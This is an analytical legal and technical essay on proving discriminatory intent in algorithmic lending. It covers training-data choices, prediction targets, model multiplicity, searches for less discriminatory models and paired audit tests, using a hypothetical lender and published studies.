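Regulation B's comment on proxies is a poor fit for deleting loans from the training data, because the comment deals with criteria and a deleted loan is not a criterion for judging anybody. But the data determine how the model weighs its criteria, so a claimant could argue that someone who deletes loans to keep group B out has "designed" the criteria with that intention. That argument seems right, and even if it fails, the credit statute bars discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction.

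A rule that looked only at inputs would miss the deletion. In 2019 HUD proposed to protect housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if their inputs were not close proxies for a protected trait and they predicted something valid, such as credit risk. In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, Xiang calls the second condition trivial unless the rule sets a minimum level of accuracy. A model trained on doctored records could have met both conditions. HUD left the provisions on algorithms out of its final rule a year later.

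### How the data can put a group at a disadvantage

If each old loan has a weight *w*, the total error that training tries to make as small as possible is

*w*₁ · error(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + *w*₂ · error(*f*(*x*₂), *y*₂) + …

where *x*₁ and *y*₁ are the first borrower's inputs and outcome, and so on. Normally every weight is 1. The lender's staff can change the result by deciding which loans enter the sum, what counts as *y*, and how much each loan weighs. Deleting a loan is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

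Suppose the lender has 40,000 old loans, of which 5,000 went to group B. The computer can reduce the total error mostly by fitting the 35,000 loans made to group A. If the signs of a reliable borrower differ between the groups, the model will be worse at recognising reliable people in group B. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the EEOC, gives the example of an employer whose few successful older workers have different credentials from its many successful younger ones. It also explains that a group may be scarce in the records because the employer turned its members away before or recruited little in their communities, or because they had less access to the technology that produces the records.

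Routine cleaning can make a group even scarcer in the training data. Suppose managers told loan officers to request extra documents from group B applicants, and the officers lent to some of them without those documents but marked their files incomplete. An analyst who now deletes all incomplete files, a common step, will remove far more of group B's loans than group A's, and may not know about the old instruction.

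Labels taken from past decisions can carry discrimination into a model more directly. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. If its analysts train a model on those decisions, each rejection counts as a correct answer, and the model reproduces the pattern. The lender avoids this by predicting repayment instead of its loan officers' choices. But repayment data can also reflect past discrimination, for instance if the lender once overcharged group B.

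Weights have a similar effect. The lender might have a good business reason to weight each loan by its size, because a default on a large loan costs more. If group A's loans average $8,000 and group B's average $4,000, group B's share of the total weight falls from 12.5% to about 6.7%. A weight that depended on group membership itself would be an open use of the trait, as in *Johnson Controls*.

### Masking

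A prejudiced developer can hide deliberate discrimination behind choices that also cause bias by accident, which *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) calls masking. The developer can deliberately skew the collection of data, insist that biased past decisions are reliable examples, or look for inputs that identify a group without seeming to. The resulting model looks like one that an honest but careless team might have built.

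Masking makes proof hard because a choice is good evidence of a discriminatory purpose only if honest people rarely make it. Suppose 60 in 100 honest lenders delete incomplete files from their training data, and every lender that wants to exclude group B does so. Learning that a lender deleted them then multiplies the odds that it meant to discriminate by only about 1.7 (100 divided by 60). If only 2 in 100 honest lenders delete them, the same fact multiplies the odds by 50.

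Several ordinary choices that all hurt group B are more suspicious than one. If six such choices were independent and each multiplied the odds that the model was designed to discriminate by 1.7, together they would multiply those odds by about 24. But such choices are seldom independent. A team that is strict about incomplete files is probably strict about other gaps, and every kind of strictness may hurt the same people. An expert who simply multiplies the factors will therefore exaggerate the case against the lender.

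Barocas and Selbst thought that masking deserved less attention than accidental discrimination. They told the EEOC that employment discrimination was already so hard to prove that prejudiced employers would gain little from complex and costly ways of hiding it. This argument was more persuasive in 2015 than it is now. Employers then still faced disparate impact claims, so hiding the motive gave only partial protection. Where intent is the only basis for a claim, hiding it is a complete defence. Hiding it is also easy, since a lender can retrain a small model on its own records in minutes and see how each deletion of records affects group B.

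They also expected accidental discrimination to be far more common than masking, which is probably still true. This helps defendants, because a judge who accepts it will want evidence about the particular lender before concluding that its staff discriminated on purpose.

### A health programme that predicted cost

The best-known study of a badly chosen prediction target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, along with their medical records and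 insurance claims. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the hospital's programme.

The algorithm did not use race. Yet at the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues traced this gap to the prediction target. The manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs, as a stand-in for the need for care. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs the next year, at $5,147 and $4,995 respectively for the median score.

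To measure how many people this affected, the researchers first ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatic entrants from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then tested the effect of the prediction target. They trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, without race as an input, and changed only what each model predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. On the remaining third, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Each model also predicted the other two targets reasonably well. The largest difference was in cost, where the patients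 ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model.

Because only the target changed, the experiment shows that the choice of target caused the difference in who would get help. It does not suggest that the manufacturer wanted to exclude Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues called cost a reasonable target, since the programme was partly meant to save money. It was also a normal one. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. After the researchers reported the problem, the manufacturer confirmed it on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients and worked with them on a target that combined cost and illness. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the new target reduced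 the bias by 86% on one measure.

### When a prediction target suggests a purpose

An intent claim against that manufacturer would almost certainly have failed. Nearly every developer predicted cost, so that choice did not show whether the manufacturer wanted to exclude Black patients or had not thought about them. A few additional facts could have changed the outcome.

The most useful evidence would be that the developer rejected a target it knew to be equally good. Suppose the manufacturer had trained both models before the launch, seen 14.1% and 26.7%, and chosen the cost model. It would have known the consequence, but under *Feeney* that knowledge is not enough. It could also have pointed to the 4.4 points of spending that the illness model missed, which is a real advantage for a client trying to save money. That defense would be much weaker if the manufacturer had promised its clients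 to find the sickest patients, because the illness model was better for that purpose. Whether two targets are equally good therefore depends on the developer's aim, and a court should look for that aim in what the developer wrote before comparing the results.

The hypothetical lender is a clearer example. Its model predicts whether a borrower will default within two years, but suppose a manager proposes predicting a single late payment instead. Group B's borrowers more often have irregular paydays, so they more often pay a few days late, but they default no more often than others with similar records. The analysts report that the new target is no better at identifying loans that lose money and would reduce group B's approvals. If the manager adopts it anyway, the lender loses profitable customers, most of them in group B, for no gain. He could still be confused or stubborn, but he can't easily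 claim that he accepted the harm as a side effect of pursuing profit, because the old target was more profitable.

A late explanation would make this worse for him. The lender's lawyers might tell the attorney general that late payments take up staff time. If nobody had thought of staff time until the complaint arrived, that reason would fail, as the newspaper's did in *McKennon*. The explanation would be more credible if, before anyone proposed the change, the lender had counted the hours its staff spent chasing late payers.

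Normal practice can be evidence for either side. A lender that predicts default for car loans and credit cards, but late payment only for the product that group B uses most, has to explain the exception. If it uses late payment for every product, it has a fairly good answer, and a better one if its competitors do the same. Industry practice is a weaker defence once people know what is wrong with it. A company that chose cost as its target in 2015 could plausibly say that it had never considered the racial effect, but a company that chooses it today does so seven years after the study came out. Even then, the study's publication proves only that the company should have known about the effect, which is closer to recklessness than to purpose.

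### Retraining with one choice reversed

Obermeyer and colleagues changed the target and kept everything else the same. An expert can test any data choice the same way if the records still exist. Before it moved online, the invented lender made many of its loans through branches. Its analysts deleted 3,000 loans from two of these branches, 2,400 of them to group B. This left 37,000 of the original 40,000 loans in the training data, and 2,600 of group B's 5,000.

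The expert first rebuilds the lender's model from the lender's code and data. The rebuilt model should approve about 4,800 people in group A and 900 in group B. If it does not, the expert has missed something and cannot trust any later comparison. The expert then puts back the 3,000 loans, retrains the model with the same inputs, settings and cut-off, and runs the 10,000 applications through the new model.

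One retraining isn't enough, because training usually involves chance. Training may start from random values and go through the loans in random order, so two runs on identical data can give slightly different models. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on tracing model behaviour to training data, deals with this carefully. It removes single examples from a small set of texts, and each run without an example uses the same starting values, order and batches as the run with it. The removed example's place in its batch is left empty so that the rest of the data does not shift. The results are then averaged over many starting points.

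The lender's expert does something similar with 20 matched pairs of runs. A third set of runs checks whether the two branches matter or whether any 3,000 loans would have had the same effect:

| Training data | Group A approved, average | Group B approved, average | Group B, lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two branches deleted, as the lender did | 4,800 | 900 | 886–913 |
| Two branches restored | 4,804 | 980 | 965–996 |
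| Two branches restored, 3,000 random loans deleted | 4,801 | 978 | 961–995 |

Deleting the two branches reduced group B's approvals by about 80, far more than chance variation between runs, while deleting random loans barely reduced them. Approvals fell because many customers of the two branches had moved recently and still repaid, and without them recent moves looked riskier than they were.

The effect of deleting the branches from the training data overlaps with the effect of the address input. Removing time at current address from the lender's model adds 100 approvals in group B, and restoring the deleted branches adds 80, but doing both adds only 110. The expert should report all three figures. Otherwise the claimant may add the first two and count 180 lost loans, or the lender may argue that the deletion hardly mattered because the address input would have excluded most of the same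 people.

The runs also help with individual claims. Suppose the lender would refuse an applicant in all 20 runs without the branches but accept her in 19 of the 20 runs with them. This is good evidence that the deletion caused her refusal. If she were accepted in only 11 of the runs with the branches, the deletion would be barely more likely than not to have caused it.

The expert also needs to compare the two models' accuracy on loans from all the branches, because test loans drawn only from the branches the lender kept will favour the lender's model. If the restored model gets 25 more predictions right on 5,000 loans from all the branches, the deletion made the lender's model slightly less accurate as well as harming group B.

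The comparison works even if nobody can explain either model. What remains is why the analysts deleted the branches.

The analysts may have had a good reason to delete the records. Suppose both branches used an old computer system that recorded a payment as late whenever it fell due on a public holiday. Deleting unreliable records is sensible, and an analyst who did it for that reason made at worst a poor decision. But suppose a third branch, whose customers were mostly in group A, used the same system, and the analysts corrected its dates and kept its loans. The lender would need to explain why they repaired only that branch's records, for instance by showing that it had kept paper copies to check against.

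It also matters whether the person who ordered the deletion knew whom the branches served. Someone at head office who saw only branch numbers could not have picked those branches because of group B.

An expert needs the lender's records to do any of this. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 American enforcement actions and lists barriers to information among five problems that need more research.

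### Tracing decisions back to training examples

The retraining experiment requires somebody to already suspect the two branches. An investigator who doesn't suspect any particular data could instead look for the training examples that most affected the decisions about group B. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines an example's influence in the usual way, as the change in some measured result when the developer retrains the model without that example. The same definition works for groups of examples.

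Measuring this directly takes one retraining per example. At a minute each, the lender's 37,000 loans would take nearly 26 days on one computer, which is slow but possible. For a large language model it is out of the question, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, so researchers estimate the answer with influence functions. In simplified form, the influence of a training example *z* on a decision *q* is

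influence ≈ *g*(*q*) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(*z*).

*g*(*z*) describes how the model's internal settings would have to change to fit the example better, and *g*(*q*) does the same for the decision. *H* measures how sharply the total error rises when the settings move, so dividing by *H* shows how far one example could have shifted them. The investigator calculates this score for every example and looks at the examples with the highest scores.

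The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change reduces the error, which is seldom true of neural networks. Recent tests of how well it works despite this have given mixed results. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most direct tests in *Under the Influence*. They separated out every sentence in a large collection of text that had a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction or a fact about the capital of Poland. They trained one language model on all the text and another without those sentences, to confirm that the first had learned the property from them. Then they checked whether three versions of the method ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always have the property, and the results varied with the property, the size of the model and the method.

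In an earlier study that Sindlinger and colleagues review, of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, the documents that supported a fact ranked in the top 500 only 30% to 55% of the time. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes conflicting evaluations, including some where a simple search for matching words did better than the formula. It also finds that repeated information in the training data makes tracing less accurate.

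Two known weaknesses matter particularly in a discrimination case. Removing one example often changes a model less than chance variation between training runs does, so a ranking of single loans may be mostly noise. Scores for single examples can also miss the combined effect of a group. Together, 3,000 loans from the two branches changed about 80 decisions, though no single loan would have changed many.

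Tracing also starts from the data the developer used, so an investigator who ranks the loans in the lender's training set will not find the deleted ones. An investigator who had the deleted records could use the same formula to estimate the effect of adding them, but retraining a model this small would be simpler.

For these reasons, a high influence score is only a lead, and an expert should confirm it by retraining the model before presenting it to a court. Retraining may be difficult if the model is large. But if the lender reads applications with a small language model that it fine-tuned on a few thousand of its own examples, an expert could remove a suspicious set of examples and repeat the fine-tuning with fairly little computation.

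The source of the examples matters as much as their influence. If the trace leads to old loans, the lender can say that it used the history it had. But if it leads to 400 applications that an analyst invented to teach the model what a bad risk looks like, and nearly all of them have names common in group B, nobody can blame the data, because the analyst made it up. The analyst may have copied the names from a list of real defaulters without noticing the pattern, but a court can reasonably expect an explanation of where they came from.

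## Does choosing a more unequal model over an equally accurate one show intent?

Even when the data and prediction target are sound, someone has to choose among the candidate models. If some of the hypothetical lender's other candidates were just as accurate and would have approved more people in group B, a claimant can ask why the manager didn't choose one of them.

### Why equally accurate models treat groups differently

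A prediction problem usually has many models that are about equally accurate, because the same number of mistakes can fall on different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. The lender's model is wrong on 570 of the 5,000 held-back loans, and a second model could be wrong on a different 570. If the first model wrongly predicts default for many reliable borrowers in group B, and the second spreads such mistakes evenly across groups, the two are equally accurate but approve different numbers of people in group B.

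Analysts get a different model whenever they change the random starting values, the sample of loans, the inputs or the way they fill gaps in the records. If they compare these models only on accuracy, they have no reason to choose the least unequal one. Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that an equally accurate but less unequal model almost always exists, and that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look for it. They acknowledge that when a model makes few mistakes, there is little room to shift them between groups.

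Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated where that limit lies. In the simplest version, a model's score is the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of bad borrowers it approves. Suppose the lender has 8,000 applicants in group A, of whom 90% would repay, and 2,000 in group B, of whom 85% would. That makes 8,900 good borrowers and 1,100 bad ones. A perfect model would score 1, and its approval rates for the two groups would differ by 5 points. The way to close this gap that lowers the score least is to refuse 400 good borrowers in group A. They are 4.5% of all good borrowers, so the score would fall to about 0.955. Any model that scores less than this has, in principle, an alternative with the same score and no gap.

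If the lender's strict cut-off accepts 5,520 good borrowers and 180 bad ones, its model scores about 0.46. The lender therefore cannot claim that a gap is mathematically unavoidable. But the less unequal rival model may be only theoretical, since building it could require knowing in advance who will repay.

Models can also use different information to reach the same decisions. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone, although gender influenced one and the other relied on facts such as income and tax history. Their approval gaps were the same, so a claimant who looked only at the gaps would not detect that one model used gender.

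### How developers search

In a disparate impact case, a claimant can win by producing a less unequal alternative that serves the company's purpose, so lenders learned to look for one first. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how lenders do this. Most described removing one input at a time and retraining. A few described building thousands of candidates and choosing the least unequal of those whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the original's.

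Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, search more thoroughly, but only among linear models, which add up weighted inputs. Their software minimizes the gap without refusing more good borrowers or approving more bad ones than the original model. It can also prove that no better linear model exists. They ran 18 audits, covering three public datasets, two kinds of original model and three sets of market conditions. They found an alternative every time, and the improvement held up on new data in 15 audits.

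One of these datasets comes from the credit-scoring company FICO. Among good borrowers, the original model's refusal rate was 13.9 percentage points higher for those with short credit files, and the alternative cut this gap to 3.3 points. A short file is not a protected trait, but lenders use it as a stand-in for groups that tend to have short files. When the researchers simulated a market in which fewer people repaid, the best alternative only reduced the gap to 9.5 points. An alternative that greatly reduces the gap for one set of applicants may therefore reduce it much less for another.

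In a simpler approach, Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 versions of each model, drew up to 100 at random, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and checked it on another. When they used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, the chosen model's gap was 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the average candidate's. For one kind of model, performance improved too. On a much smaller German credit dataset, the search made no reliable difference.

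Laufer and colleagues found a problem with using rejected models as evidence of intent. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the candidate with the smallest gap between groups in testing had the smallest gap on new data only 30% to 37% of the time. A lender that honestly tries to choose the least unequal model will therefore often reject one that later turns out to be less unequal, and they warn against punishing it for that. An intent claim depends on what the lender's own tests showed when it chose its model.

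The best-documented search for a less unequal model at a real lender involved Upstart, Sharma's employer. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored Upstart's models from 2020 to 2024 under an agreement with two advocacy groups. In its summary of the final report, Relman Colfax (2024) says it found no quantitative evidence that any input was a close proxy for a protected group, but it found lower approval rates for Black applicants and a model it believed was a viable alternative. Black, Koepke and colleagues report that the monitor treated an alternative as equivalent if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart replied that the monitor's alternative "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and offered one of its own, which the monitor did not validate.

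The two sides never agreed on how close an alternative model's accuracy must be to the original's. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* quotes the monitor criticising the assumption that an alternative must perform exactly as well as the original. A company that sincerely rejects an alternative because it is less accurate accepts unequal outcomes "in spite of" the harm, which *Feeney* allows.

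### From a search to evidence of purpose

When a claimant has to prove intent, showing that an equally accurate but less unequal model was available isn't enough to win the case, but it can help. It weakens the lender's explanation that it needed this particular model to predict default. If the lender found the alternative itself, that also proves it knew the gap was avoidable. Black et al. (2024) suggest in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that if a claimant offers a workable alternative and the company refuses to adopt it, the refusal may itself point to discriminatory intent.

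That inference depends on when the company refused. A refusal before launch is much better evidence of why the company chose the model than a refusal during a lawsuit, which shows what it wants at that point and may only be an attempt to protect its legal position.

A claimant can also compare the lender's model with hundreds of others to see whether its gap is unusual. The closest precedent is redistricting, where an expert uses a computer to draw thousands of maps under neutral rules, such as equal population and compact districts, and checks where the legislature's map falls among them. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), an expert generated 24,518 maps of North Carolina's congressional districts. More than 99% of them would have elected at least one more Democrat than the Republican legislature's map. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that federal courts could not hear the complaint,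 because it concerned only party advantage.

### The missing maps in South Carolina

Five years later, the complaint in *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024) was about race. Republican legislators had redrawn a congressional district around Charleston to make it safer for their party, raising its expected Republican vote from about 53% to 54%. A trial court found that the mapmaker had used a racial target to keep the district about 17% Black. Sorting voters mainly by race is usually unconstitutional. But as in Louisiana, race and party overlap closely, so either motive could have produced similar lines.

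The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. One of the challengers' experts had compared the map with thousands of computer-drawn ones, but the majority gave the comparison little weight because his program did not account for the legislators' party goal. None of the experts had offered a map that made the district as Republican as the legislators wanted with a significantly better racial balance. Because such maps are easy to draw, the majority told judges to treat their absence as an "implicit concession" that the challengers could not draw one. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that, according to the Court's own 2017 opinion, challengers did not need an alternative map. In *Callais*, the Court has since made similar demands in cases under the Voting Rights Act.

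By this reasoning, a claimant against the lender would need rival models that meet the lender's stated goals, not just models that are accurate in some general sense. In other ways, the comparison with redistricting is less favourable to lenders. The majority in *Alexander* started from a presumption that legislators act in good faith, which federal law does not extend to private companies. A lender would also have to explain a model whose inputs it chose, whereas legislators can point to where voters live.

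An alternative model is harder to produce than an alternative map, though. Anyone can draw maps from census data, but *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that the straightforward ways to find an alternative model require the trained model or a large part of its training data. A judge who treated a missing alternative as a concession by the claimant before the lender had handed over its data would be demanding something they could not produce.

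### Where the lender's model ranks

Suppose an expert obtains the lender's data and trains several thousand models, varying the starting values, the settings, the inputs and the treatment of incomplete records. She sets each model's cut-off to approve 5,700 people, so that none looks better because it lends more. She keeps 1,000 that match the deployed model's accuracy, which she defines as at least 4,420 correct predictions on the 5,000 held-back loans. The typical model has a gap of 12 points, with 4,752 approvals in group A and 948 in group B. Only 10 have a gap of 15 points or more, as the deployed model does.

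The deployed model's rank is

(10 + 1) / (1,000 + 1) ≈ 1.1%.

The 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the deployed model itself. If the lender had picked blindly from the same pool, its model would have been equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks, so the chance of it being among the 11 most unequal would be about 1.1%. Because the pool is only a sample, a count of 10 is compatible with a true share of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

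The result depends heavily on what the expert allows to vary:

| What varies in the pool | Models with a gap of at least 15 points | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting values only | 480 of 1,000 | 48% |
| Starting values, settings, inputs and treatment of incomplete records, but every model uses time at the current address | 90 of 1,000 | 9.1% |
| The same, with time at the current address optional | 10 of 1,000 | 1.1% |

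In the first row, every model uses the lender's inputs and repeats its deletion of the two branches, so the deployed model looks ordinary among near-copies of itself. The lender's expert would probably argue for the second row because time at the current address is a legitimate fact about a borrower. But the claimant disputes the manager's request for that input, and a pool in which every model uses it cannot show its effect. The claimant's expert should vary the disputed choices, hold the undisputed ones fixed, and write down the recipe before seeing any results, so that she cannot try twenty recipes and report the worst rank.

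The Supreme Court raised similar doubts about maps in *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), a case on Alabama's congressional districts. It observed that the experts' programs had left out some of the criteria that mapmakers normally use, and that there were trillions of trillions of possible maps. There are also far more possible lending models than anyone could train. The candidates that the lender's analysts actually trained are the hardest pool to dispute. But if they trained only 20 others and the deployed model was the most unequal of all 21, its rank would be 1/21, or 4.8%, which is much weaker evidence.

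### Accuracy and the lender's real aim

Two models can make the same number of mistakes and earn different profits. Gillis and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a lender needs about three good loans to cover one default. Suppose the deployed model would approve 300 bad loans and refuse 270 good ones, while a rival would approve 350 bad loans and refuse 220 good ones. Both make 570 mistakes, but the deployed model's mistakes cost the lender the profit from 3 × 300 + 270 = 1,170 good loans, and the rival's cost the profit from 1,270. Switching to the equally accurate rival would therefore lose the lender the profit from 100 good loans. This is why Gillis and colleagues require an alternative to match the original on both kinds of mistake.

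Models are also hard to compare on old data, because the lender has no repayment records for people it refused and must wait years to see how new loans turn out. Laufer and colleagues point out that someone could easily exploit this with hindsight. A rule that approves exactly the old borrowers who repaid, and then every new applicant, is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap in approval rates on the new, but no lender could use it. They propose that courts ask how well a rival model could reasonably be expected to perform on new applicants. Good expected performance is easiest to defend for a rival of the same type as the lender's model. A huge neural network that beats a simple scorecard on the data used to build the scorecard may only have memorised those data.

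However, a lender that can define its aim after comparing the models can rule out every alternative. Black, Koepke and colleagues note that each extra requirement reduces the number of equivalent models, and they want companies to justify their requirements. Sharma reports the opposing argument, that a lender need not adopt an alternative that fails its business objective, however the lender defines it. As with the choice of prediction target, the requirements that count in an intent case are those the lender wrote down before it compared the models, even if they are strict.

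A lender's other practices can also show whether accuracy was its real reason for choosing a model. A participant in the interviews by Black, Bogen and colleagues asked why firms that let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it would accept no loss to narrow a gap between groups. Another said that modellers treated a difference of 0.000001 on a standard performance measure as meaningful. Such double standards suggest that accuracy may be a pretext. But they seem to be common in the industry, so on their own they are weak evidence of one manager's motive. A lender can also answer that it did not choose the slippage, whereas it would have to choose the less accurate model.

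### Three histories behind the same rank

In the first possible history, the analysts sorted the candidates by accuracy and the manager took the top one. Nobody calculated approvals by group. Many banks prevent model builders from doing so by giving the demographic data to a separate team. One engineer told Black, Bogen and colleagues that when a model failed the other team's test, its builders were told to change it but could not see the analysis. Here the manager had no discriminatory purpose, and the 1.1% is bad luck or the result of an earlier choice, such as deleting the two branches.

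In another version of the facts, the manager had a table showing each candidate's accuracy and approvals by group. He saw that the deployed model had one of the widest approval gaps and chose it because it did not need an expensive new data feed. Under *Feeney*, the lender wins because he chose the model to avoid that expense, not to produce the gap. In the interviews, participants said executives may decide that an alternative is not worth its cost, and some firms write a memo listing the alternatives and why they rejected them.

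In the last history, the manager either sorted the same table by approvals in group B and picked a model from those with the fewest, or rejected the first 40 candidates and told the analysts to keep training, then accepted a model no more accurate than the earlier ones. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes an honest search as one in which a firm keeps training models for as long as the expected reduction in the gap is worth the effort. A log in which training continued until the gap was wide enough would show a search for a larger gap instead. This manager chose the model because of the harm, and the lender is liable.

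Only the lender's records can distinguish these histories, by showing whether the manager saw the table, when she saw it and what she asked for next.

### How far a rare result goes

A rank of 1.1% does not mean that the chance of an innocent explanation is 1.1%. Suppose one lender in 100 wants a wide gap and always picks from the most unequal models, while the other 99 ignore the gap. Of 10,000 lenders, 100 would have such a rank on purpose, and about 109 of the remaining 9,900 would have it by chance. Slightly fewer than half of the lenders with this rank would therefore have discriminated intentionally, too few to meet the civil standard of proof. An enforcer who screened every lender in the state and sued those with the worst ranks would make this mistake. The rank is much more persuasive against a lender the enforcer already had reason to suspect, for example because an employee had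 complained.

The calculation also favors the claimant because it wrongly assumes that honest lenders choose models at random. If the cheapest or simplest models tend to have wide gaps between groups, many lenders will choose a model ranked like this one for ordinary commercial reasons.

A lender can avoid the second and third histories by never comparing approval rates. Black, Koepke and colleagues want the law to impose a duty to search for less unequal models before using one, but they propose this for disparate impact law and new regulation. A ban on intentional discrimination does not require anyone to search. Failing to search could at most be a departure from the lender's normal procedure, if it usually searched.

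The records may become scarcer. The people whom Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed said they searched for alternatives mainly because of regulators' examinations, and one said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review." Since those interviews, the CFPB has removed the effects test, which gives lenders less reason to create the table that would expose the third manager. A lender that uses such a table to narrow the gap also takes a legal risk (discussed in a later section).

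### What courts have done with such comparisons

No court appears to have accepted the choice of a more unequal model over an equally accurate one as proof of intent to discriminate. Courts have had few opportunities to do so. Gillis and colleagues found that even in disparate impact cases about lending and housing, judges rarely reach the question of whether a less discriminatory alternative existed, and regulators usually settle before anyone argues it in detail. Chien and colleagues identified research gaps from 15 enforcement actions, and the first they list is how to find an equally accurate but less unequal model.

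A judge could still admit the comparison as circumstantial evidence under *Arlington Heights*, since it helps show how large the impact is and whether the lender's usual priorities explain it. The claimant would have a stronger case than the challengers in *Alexander* if she could also produce a specific model that met the lender's recorded aims, including profit, and approved 948 people in group B instead of 900. If the manager had seen that model in her table before choosing, she would have to explain under oath why she rejected it.

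## What can testing a model from outside show?

A refused applicant or a civil rights group usually lacks the lender's data, which they would need to retrain its model or rank it among rivals. They can still submit applications and compare the decisions. In a paired test, two applications are identical except for a signal of a protected trait, such as the applicant's name. If the decisions differ consistently over many pairs, the signal caused the difference. Campaigners and economists had used this method on landlords and employers for decades before anyone tried it on software.

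### Testers, then CVs

American fair-housing groups sent out pairs of testers, one Black and one white, who reported matching incomes and asked the same agent about the same kind of apartment. The Department of Housing and Urban Development ran a national version in 40 metropolitan areas in 1977. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a company near Richmond, Virginia, had allegedly told a Black tester that it had no vacancies and a white tester that it did. The Black tester had never meant to rent, but the Supreme Court let her sue because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about vacancies.

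Jobs were harder to test this way. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, described problems with sending actors to interviews. No two people are really alike, the actors know what the study is about, and they cost so much that studies use few pairs, so one badly matched pair can decide the result. In 2001 and 2002, the two economists instead answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs, and gave each one, at random, a distinctively white or distinctively Black name.

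Employers called back 9.65% of the white-named applicants and 6.45% of the Black-named ones, a difference about equal to the effect of eight extra years of experience. Most advertisements got four CVs, two with white names and two with Black names, so the economists could also check which group each employer favoured. Of the employers, 111 favoured the white names, 46 favoured the Black names and 1,166 treated both alike, mostly because they called nobody back.

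In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) used the method to test particular companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers. For each company they chose up to 125 vacancies, all in different counties, so that one prejudiced branch manager could not account for the result. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25%. The fifth of companies with the widest gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. The researchers named 23 companies as discriminating, using a method they expected to be wrong about at most one of them.

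An employer who contacts applicants less often because their names sound Black has treated them differently because of race, whatever the motive. But Kline and colleagues were unsure whether an audit alone would be enough to win a disparate treatment case. They thought it might help build one or help an agency decide where to investigate.

### The same test on a model

A model, unlike a manager, can be given the same CV thousands of times without earlier readings affecting later ones. An individual can also run the test on a small scale. One applicant exposed the tutoring company iTutorGroup this way by changing a date of birth. Kim and Eisler note that language models' answers vary somewhat at random, but that the overall pattern is stable enough to test.

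The hypothetical lender's credit model does not use applicants' names. But suppose the lender also uses a language model to read each application, including the name, and recommend approval or refusal. A tester writes 1,000 applications and submits each one twice, once under a name common in group A and once under a name common in group B.

| | Group B version approved | Group B version refused |
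|---|---|---|
| Group A version approved | 450 | 120 |
| Group A version refused | 60 | 370 |

In 820 pairs the two versions got the same answer. If the name made no difference, each of the other 180 pairs would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like 180 tosses of a coin. Heads would come up about 90 times, give or take 6.7, and here it came up 120 times. McNemar's test, the standard calculation for such pairs, gives the same result in one line:

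(120 − 60) / √(120 + 60) ≈ 4.5 standard errors.

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100,000 tests. Pairing also makes the experiment more sensitive. If the tester had sent 1,000 applications under group A names and a different 1,000 under group B names, the same approval rates of 57% and 51% would have been only 2.7 standard errors apart, because the applications themselves would have differed.

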